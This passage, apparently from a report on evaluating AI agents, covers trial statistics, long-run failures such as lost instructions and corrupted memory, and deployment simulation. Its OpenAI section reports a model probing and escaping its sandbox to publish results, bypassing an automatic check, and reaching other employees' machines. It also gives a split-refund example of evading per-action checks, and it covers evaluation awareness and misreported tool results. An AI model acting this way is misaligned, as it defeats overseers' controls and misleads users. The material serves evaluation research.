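Repeating each task is often easier than writing more tasks. Wang separates two sources of chance: the agent's behaviour varies between trials of the same task, and the suite contains only some of the tasks it might have contained. Extra trials reduce only the first, but Wang found that it was usually the larger once the results were paired by task. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing lowered the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8. Also averaging over many answers to each problem lowered it to between 2 and 4.

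Suppose three quarters of the variation in the retailer's paired results comes from differences between trials. If five trials per task showed the same average loss of 4 points, the interval would shrink from ±5.5 to ±3.5 points, running from −7.5 to −0.5. Even unlimited trials could not narrow it below about ±2.8 points, because there are still only 200 tasks.

The team has to average the five trials of each task before it calculates the standard error. Entering all 1,000 of a version's trials in the formula would give ±2.5 points, but the formula assumes that results are independent, and Miller warns that repeated answers to the same question are not. The five trials of the kettle task, for example, all involve the same customer.

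Tasks can also be related. If the 200 tasks were 50 requests worded four ways each, an agent that misunderstands one request might fail all four versions, so the team should group the results by request. When Miller made this correction on published question sets, the standard error grew by 10% on one and tripled on another. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature just to get steadier results, because the team would then be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one it intends to use.

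If repeating every trial is too expensive, a team can repeat part of the comparison. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) ran every coding agent once per problem on each side of the comparison in its main experiment and applied McNemar's test. It then repeated both sides twice with one of its two models to measure how much the results changed from run to run.

### Comparing failure modes

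The overall drop of 4 points is inconclusive, so the team looks at its 14 failure modes. The one that stands out is making a refund without an identity check, which version A did in one run and version B did in eight. If the two versions were equally likely to make this mistake, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.04), so the increase is significant by the usual 5% standard.

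However, the team has made 14 comparisons and noticed the most striking one. If nothing had changed and the 14 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The retailer's actual chance is probably somewhat lower, because rare failures can't easily trigger an alarm. At least six runs have to change, all in the same direction, before *p* falls below 0.05. The chance can also be lower when the tests are related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

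The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation it brought the false-alarm rate down to about 4%. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after correction by either method.

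With 14 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.0036, and the rise in unchecked refunds is far from significant at that level. Even if A had never issued a refund without identifying the recipient, B would have had to do so in ten runs for the increase to count as significant. The correction reduces false alarms but misses more real failures, which may be the wrong trade-off for a serious failure mode such as this one.

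A targeted rerun avoids the choice. The team reads B's eight runs and finds that in most of them the customer gave an order number in her first message, which the agent may have accepted as proof of identity. It writes 100 new tasks like these and runs both versions on each. It needs no correction because it is testing a single failure mode, chosen beforehand. Suppose A skips the check in 2 tasks and B in 15, with one task in common. The versions then differ on 15 tasks, and only B fails in 14 of them. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 1,000 attempts, so the team concludes that the problem is real and also knows when it occurs. If A had failed in 2 tasks and B in 3, the original rise would look more like chance, although B's true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 8%.

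The team needs the new tasks because rerunning only the eight that B failed would be misleading. The team chose those eight because B failed them, so B would probably fail fewer of them the second time even if nothing had changed. Pooling the old and new results would also bias the final figure, because the old results include the failures used to choose the tasks.

The team can also divide its results by kind of task. *CASPER* (2026) recommends tracking regressions in slices, which are groups of related cases on which an agent should perform about equally well. A failure on one case may be chance, and a problem that affects only one kind of case may barely change the overall score. In Chishti and colleagues' small trial with 25 prompts, newer models did worse at producing structured data, while results for login and database code stayed stable. The retailer might find that half of B's 20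 lost tasks involve payments split between two cards. But each slice adds another comparison, so the team should choose its slices before it sees the results.

### Keeping a series comparable

Over a year, the retailer will add failure modes, replace its LLM judge and retire old tasks. Any of these changes can cause a sudden rise or fall in the graph that has nothing to do with the agent. How the team corrects for this depends on whether it can reuse old transcripts.

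When the list of failure modes changes, relabelling a sample of the stored transcripts keeps versions comparable, as the section on failure types explained. Similarly, a new judge can be run on the old version's transcripts. For example, suppose the old judge flagged 9% of A's transcripts for needless handovers, and the new judge flags 12% of the same transcripts. If the new judge also flags 12% of B's runs, the apparent rise from 9% comes from the change of judge. The judge may also make different mistakes on B's runs than on A's, as described earlier. Rerunning a judge requires full transcripts, which is a good reason to keep them as well as the scores.

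When the team replaces part of its suite, it should run the current version once on the old suite and once on the new one. Suppose version A passes 86% of the old suite and 81% of the new, harder one, and version B later passes 84% of the new suite. A graph that ignored the change would show the pass rate falling from 86% to 84%, although B scored 3 points higher than A on the same tasks. The team should start a new line on the graph when the suite changes instead of adding 5 points to every later score. The 5-point gap comes from one version and a limited number of trials, and it might be larger or smaller for another version.

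### When a suite is too easy

A suite's scores can remain comparable between versions but stop being informative. Anthropic calls a suite saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. Large improvements then produce small changes in the score. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests that captured those gains.

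Saturation can also hide a decline. If version A succeeds in 99.5% of trials and a later version in 98%, then with one trial per task they will typically fail one and four of the 200 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. With ten trials per task, they would fail about 10 and 40 of 2,000 trials. If each version were equally reliable on every task, pass^10 would fall from 95% to 82%. Repeated trials help keep an easy regression suite useful, but the team needs harder tasks to detect a decline on difficult requests that the suite doesn't include.

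### When fewer tasks are enough

The 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests starting with can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose that, out of 50 tasks, an agent with a new prompt fails 12 that it used to pass and passes 2 that it used to fail. If the prompt made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the team has strong evidence that the new prompt is worse.

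Mature agents change by smaller amounts, and testing them fully can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop on one scenario takes about 100 trials, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. Fifty scenarios would then need 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 for agents that cost $5 to $15 per run. The estimate of 100 trials is about right if the old version's success rate is already known and near 90%. If the team has to measure both versions, it needs about 210 trials of each, by the standard formula. A sequential test can save trials, because the team checks the evidence after each one and stops once it is strong enough. Bhardwaj reports that this reduced the number of trials by 78% in three scenarios. The test must be designed for repeated checking, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant produces many more false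 alarms.

Another way is to run only part of the suite. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. Its full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 287 earlier runs to choose a smaller set of questions, then checked how closely that set predicted the full score in 287 later runs. These were the average errors in the predicted score.

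| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive selection | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

To build the fixed set, they estimated each question's difficulty from the earlier runs, sorted the questions from easiest to hardest, divided them into equal groups and took the question nearest the middle of each group. The adaptive method chooses each question according to the agent's answers so far, favouring questions that would be most informative about its abilities. The adaptive method was the most accurate, but Meta deployed the fixed set. It is simpler to run, and the team can still compare results question by question because every version answers the same questions.

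She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent almost always passed or almost always failed. This saved less work for the same accuracy. It is also poorly suited to finding regressions, because the team would never notice if the agent started failing a question they had stopped running.

The fixed set worked nearly as well on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.5 points for 200 questions, and one day of earlier runs was enough to choose it. But She and Lin measured only how well it reproduced overall scores and rankings, not whether it would catch a regression. A smaller set is certainly worse at catching rare failures. If the retailer ran the same proportion of its own suite, about 77 tasks, it would see only about three of B's eight refunds without an identity check and would probably miss A's single case. The retailer could use a reduced suite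 for daily checks on the overall pass rate and run all 200 tasks before it compares failure modes. She and Lin recommend choosing the questions again after any major change to the model, prompt, tools or harness, and running the full benchmark periodically to check that the smaller set still predicts the full score.

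## What routine tests miss in long-running agents

The comparisons so far use tasks that the refund agent finishes in about a dozen steps. Suppose the retailer wants version B to work through each night's requests in one session of about 80 customers and 1,000 steps, keeping notes as it goes. A version that does well on the 200 short tasks could still fail on most nights, because a long run has more steps that can go wrong and some failures begin only after the agent has been working for hours.

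### Exposure to error

In a simple model, every step carries the same small chance *q* of a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the whole run. The agent then gets through *n* steps with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | Success over 12 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.5% |

A test of 200 twelve-step tasks would barely distinguish these two agents. The worse one would fail two or three tasks and the better one probably none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But over a whole night, the better agent succeeds more than twice as often.

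Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right:

number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693 steps without a failure, and raising that rate to 99.99% increases the number to about 6,900. An improvement too small to notice in a short test can therefore let an agent complete runs ten times as long with the same odds.

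*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. If every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, the agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, its half-life. The agent should then have an 80% success rate on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about one hour.

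### When the risk changes during a run

A constant failure rate is a convenient starting assumption, but the risk can rise or fall during a run. Agents often correct rejected tool calls, so many errors are not fatal. An agent can also lose an instruction or save a false note, which makes every later step riskier, and a short test may end before this happens.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the risk stays constant, using a task simple enough to rule out planning as the source of errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

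To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the researchers made more of them wrong. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes, so such mistakes may contribute less to the decline in current agents.

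In METR's results, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord concluded from this in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the results can't support this conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

For example, suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 0.01% risk. The agent will complete 80% of the 50-step tasks and 48% of the 500-step tasks. If all tasks were equally risky, 80% at 50 steps would imply only 11% at 500. The agent therefore seems to become safer as it works, even though the risk per step stays constant within each task, because nearly all the successful 500-step tasks come from the safer half.

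Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the risk within each task is constant, two runs of a 50-step task should both succeed as often as one run of a 100-step task, which is 68% of the time in this example. If both succeed more often than that, the risk is rising within the task. On METR's data, this test pointed to rising average risk for all five frontier models in an older release. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao thinks answering the question will require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

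The retailer could easily do this by running queues of 10, 40 and 80 requests, in random order, and comparing the error rate on the last ten requests of each queue. If the rate rises with queue length, the agent is getting worse during the session, and the team then needs to find the cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found no tested general theory of how they deteriorate, and some of the reported patterns contradict each other. There is better evidence about individual causes.

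### Forgotten instructions and drifting goals

An agent can stop following an instruction that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 trials on a simulated fault in a web application. On the second turn, each model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, a scripted prompt requested a long report, and code checked the report against all eight rules.

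Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens, far less than these models can read, so the policy was always available. Failures became more common as the text grew longer, and the number of turns made no clear additional difference.

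Formatting rules are easy to check, but a request for a long report encourages bullet points. A rule about money might hold up better, though Gamage did not test this. The result still matters for monitoring, because if the retailer checks only that the agent logs every refund, it could see perfect compliance long after the agent has stopped obeying a ban on promising delivery dates. Gamage found that repeating the rules before compliance declined kept it high.

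Agents can also drift from their assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market, then exposed them to competing objectives or had them spend a long time on a subsidiary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its original goal for up to 100,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents drifted more often by failing to act, such as not selling shares that no longer suited the goal, than by making wrong trades. If a refund agent stopped paying valid refunds, a test that checks only for incorrect refunds would miss it.

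More recent agents resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they mostly kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits. But when they started from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. The retailer could have the same problem if it replaced A with B and let B continue from A's notes.

### What summaries leave out

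A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the history, then discards the original and continues from the summary. Researchers call this compaction. Agents can lose information in other ways, such as through a bug that kept clearing Claude Code's old reasoning, but compaction is a normal part of a long run.

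Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30.

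The researchers then repeated the instruction in the message, starting from the same summaries and mailboxes. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction explains much of the damage but not all. In one session the paper describes, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent received a rule, worked through other material and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. Each model had 27 trials per condition.

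| What the agent had when the request arrived | Trials that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary with the rule added back | 0% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

Compaction mainly weakened rules specific to the company. Violations of those rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Violations of a $100 spending limit, which is similar to the retailer's refund limit, rose by 43 points. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

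Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the problem may be less severe in practice. Violations rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit. They did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness kept unchanged. The retailer should therefore put permanent rules in the system prompt and have its harness add temporary ones back after every summary.

An ordinary benchmark may not detect the loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had frontier models reproduce research papers, rebuild software and train small language models, and varied when the harness compacted the models' history. More frequent compaction did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing the research papers.

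The software tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out about two. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but not the rules, which were only in the conversation. Losing the rules didn't explain the cheating in these tests, which began before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. According to an LLM judge, the summaries kept 81% of the instructions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, most of them about other subjects, and found that summaries kept only 17% of the inserted instructions. The loss evidently varies widely with the model and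 the material, so the retailer has to measure its own loss rate.

### Errors stored in memory

Some agents save notes for later use, and a wrong note can cause failures long after the original mistake. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long dialogues. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records were still in memory. A distorted record raised the failure rate by 43 points, and the agent quoted it in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and only 10 when other records or saved images supported the right answer. If the refund agent wrongly notes that opened goods get a full refund, it is more likely to recover if it can still read the policy itself.

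An agent can also end up with several copies of one wrong rule in its memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. The rule influences what the agent does, the agent saves a record of the run, and it later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule then leaves the copy in memory.

One study tested agents over ten rounds of memory updates on household, shopping and science tasks. A method that saves general lessons reduced Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks to 7%, from 29% for a plain agent. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same method raised success from 70% to 88%. The best method overall kept records of past runs, wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded that guidance. It scored highest in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Earlier lessons were associated with similar later ones,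 but the study did not establish that one caused the other.

Agents with memory can also fail for reasons unrelated to it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. An LLM judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item was wrong. In others, it was valid but the agent misused it or applied it to the wrong kind of task. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 48%, some of which may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

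*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors could also remain in an agent's memory for a while without affecting its replies. Repairing the memory removed more of the later damage than repairing the conversation, and doing both removed nearly all of it. If the retailer corrects a wrong promise to a customer, it should also check the note that led to the promise.

### OpenAI's long-running model

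An obstacle that stops one agent may only delay a more persistent one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of this. It describes an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that the pre-release tests had not captured.

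In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up on the submission, so a test that ended after 30 minutes would have shown no difference between them and the new one.

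In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and the model then bypassed the check, telling the user that it was doing so. OpenAI's controls evaluated one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

The refund agent could do something similar on a small scale. If a customer is owed $180 and the agent can pay only up to $100 at a time without approval, it might make two payments of $90. Both would pass a check on individual payments, so the retailer would need a check that adds up all the refunds on an order.

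OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI describes the ones they missed as low in severity. In one of those, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI then restored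 limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

Almost all of this is self-reported. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions, incidents, replays or false alarms, and mentions no outside review. Outsiders can check one part, because the contest submission was public and six later record entries cite it. The replays are also hard to interpret without figures. OpenAI notes that the model may not have attempted the same action again, so an uneventful replay doesn't prove that the safeguards would have stopped that action. The claim of no serious circumvention covers only this internal deployment. A day after publishing the account, OpenAI disclosed a separate security incident involving Hugging Face.

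Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, objects mainly that the safeguards catch the model's attempts but do little to remove its tendency to make them. The case of the private solutions supports this objection. The model openly described how it got round the check, so it had not simply forgotten an instruction, and remembering instructions better would probably not have stopped it. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI does not explain why its earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only afterwards. OpenAI says that doing better on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no measurements.

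A monitor that reads whole runs also has to act in time. *PASTABench* (2026) tests this with 1,139 runs, each marked at the first visible sign of risk and at the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm between these two points. Finding out what went wrong afterwards may be harder. In *HINTBench* (2026), a set of 596 long runs without any attacker, models were reasonably good at recognising a risky run but much worse at finding the risky step.

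### Several agents working together

Agents that seem safe individually can cause problems when they interact. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network with LLM agents to study extreme events such as market crashes. To find what caused each event, they replaced some of the agents' actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and divided responsibility using Shapley values.

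In the economy, the risk usually built up early. With GPT-4o mini, the agents had accumulated most of it about 30% of the way through the period before the event. In the social network, most of it appeared just before the event. A small group of agents usually contributed most of the risk. Many of the models were small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. Still, an investigator who reads only the end of the logs could miss the cause of an event like those in the economy.

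Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that reorders stock. If the refund agent records broken kettles as fit for resale, the stock agent will order too few replacements. The refund agent's tests would pass because every customer got the right refund, and the stock agent would have ordered sensibly based on the numbers it received. Only a test that runs both agents for several simulated days would show the shortage.

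### Why long tests are scarce

Longer tests are the obvious way to find these failures, but few suites include them. METR's suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. If an agent passed four of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

Repeating the five tasks would not help much, because an agent tends to either pass or fail all its attempts at a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

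Human baselines are scarce for the same reason. Timing three skilled people on each of 100 sixteen-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Running the agents is expensive too. Salle and colleagues cite cost as the reason they used only three of the 20 papers in one benchmark. They did two runs for each set-up.

Short tests can't fully replace long ones. Albayaydh and colleagues found across their 27 papers that good results on parts of a task did not reliably lead to success on the whole task. The time a task would take a person can also be a misleading measure of its length. The retailer's session would keep a person busy for many hours because it contains 80 small jobs, none of them difficult. An agent that can complete a hard 16-hour programming task might still forget a refund rule after the second summary.

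### Tests that reach the late part of a run

The most realistic option is to simulate the business over a long period. The retailer could simulate a week of trading in which customers write in, parcels arrive and the refund policy changes, while the agent keeps its notes throughout. This can reveal gradual drift and failures that nobody predicted, but it is expensive. If one night costs $20 to simulate, 300 nights cost $6,000, and even 300 nights without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 1% a night. The simulation is also limited to surprises that its builders thought of or that arise from its rules.

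For each simulated night, the team should record whether the agent broke a rule and, if so, when it first did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this because it distinguishes agents that fail immediately from agents that deteriorate. Versions A and B might each break a rule on 20 nights in 100, A usually within 50 steps and B only after step 700. A 50-step test would catch most of A's failures and none of B's.

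Starting from saved late states takes fewer steps. The team could run ten sessions to step 900, save each one, and continue it 20 times for another 100 steps. That takes 29,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for 200 complete sessions. But the 200 endings come from only ten histories, so the team has to treat them as ten groups when it calculates its margin of error. It must also restore the agent's notes and the database exactly. The saved sessions should come from the version under test, because version B may continue a pattern that version A started. This method misses any failure whose early stages do not appear in the ten histories.

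Planting faults takes even fewer resources, and the team knows where each fault is. The retailer could put a false note about opened goods into the agent's memory before request 40, then count how many wrong refunds follow and check whether the agent ever consults the policy. The retailer should also run the same requests without the note for comparison. This test measures how well the agent recovers from an error but not how often it makes one. Natural errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones, as they were for the LLM judge on the simulated support desk.

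To test whether the agent retains early instructions, the retailer could tell it at the start of the night not to refund a recalled toaster until the safety team replies. The retailer could then place a refund request for the toaster at position 10, 40 or 75, in separate runs because an earlier request might remind the agent of the rule. Code can check the database for a refund, and the team should also read the latest summary to see whether it still contains the rule. These checks add little to the cost of a long run, but they cover only the rules someone chose to test.

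The team also needs some runs in which the agent never receives the rule. Chen's agents avoided the forbidden action in 53% of trials without seeing the rule, so an agent that had forgotten it could still have passed about half of the checks.

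## Forecasting failures from past production data

Tests can reveal ways that version B fails, but before releasing it, the retailer also needs to know how often it will fail with real customers. The retailer's test tasks are a poor guide to this frequency because its staff chose the situations. B skipped the identity check in 15 of the 100 tasks where the customer opens with an order number. If B checks all other customers, then in a month of 10,000 requests it will skip the check about 30 times if 2% of customers open with an order number, and about 300 times if 20% do.

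### Why hard prompts give poor forecasts

Developers of large models have the same problem. OpenAI tests each new model on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, says that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates on challenging prompts and in actual use for several OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in only 0.063% of its responses in ChatGPT.

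Scores on hard prompts often don't rise and fall with the real failure rates, which makes them less useful for forecasting. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell by 44% in real use. On extremism, every model had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts, although the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. A new model can improve on the conversations where its predecessor failed and start failing in others that the prompt set doesn't include.

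### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. A model that is more careful when it identifies a task as graded will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is if it is careless because it treats nothing in the test as real.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. The table shows their figures and one from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same study. In simulated deployment, the model writes new responses to real past conversations.

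| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript afterwards, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.8–76% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |

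The format of traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`, seems to be the main reason the model detects them almost perfectly. This result shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two measures cover awareness during the work, but only when it appears in the recorded reasoning. The retailer's 200 tasks probably have giveaways too, such as customers who explain everything in one tidy message.

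Evaluation awareness is also common in newer models. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. References to being tested appeared in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

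### Deployment simulation in five steps

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, reduces both problems by taking its test situations from real use.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in a set-up as close to the real product as possible.
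3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any that matter to the list, fix a grader for each kind of failure, and record the share of responses that it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, the team can use it to forecast a rate. If 2% of the retailer's customers open with an order number, about 2% of the sampled conversations will too, so the team doesn't have to guess in advance that this detail matters. The team must validate the graders, as it would any LLM judge, and then freeze them before release, because changing one afterwards could create or hide a difference.

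The fifth step lets the retailer check its forecast against what happened. If it forecasts 24 false announcements per 10,000 responses and then counts 90, it knows how far to trust its next forecast. Ordinary tests don't allow this check. A pass rate of 86% on a suite of invented test cases doesn't predict how often the agent will fail with customers, so later results can't prove it wrong.

### Results from four releases

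Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

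The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts about six weeks later. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were made retrospectively.

When a failure's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all tracked categories. On the kinds of content that the challenging prompts also cover, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were the extremism scores of zero, which could not indicate a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance, with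 the simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9.

The forecasts of exact rates had a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. A simpler method is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than this assumption. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66). Four of the 20 failures, with rates given per 100,000 responses, show why the overall result was so weak.

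| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The forecast suggested that this failure would almost disappear, but its rate tripled. The simulation's large gain on tool results nearly cancelled its large loss on untrue facts in the score, so calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

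The simulation forecast 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold better than the old rate did, but only 3 of the 9 others. Williams and colleagues emphasise the failures that changed most because large changes matter most for a release, but the old rate is bound to forecast worse the more a failure's rate changes, and before release the team doesn't know which rates will change. The simulation also beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

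The search for new failures has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's simulated responses would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this search in retrospect, and the failure was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence that a search would find rarer or subtler failures. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the search found no new kind of failure.

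### Changed conversations and unfaithful environments

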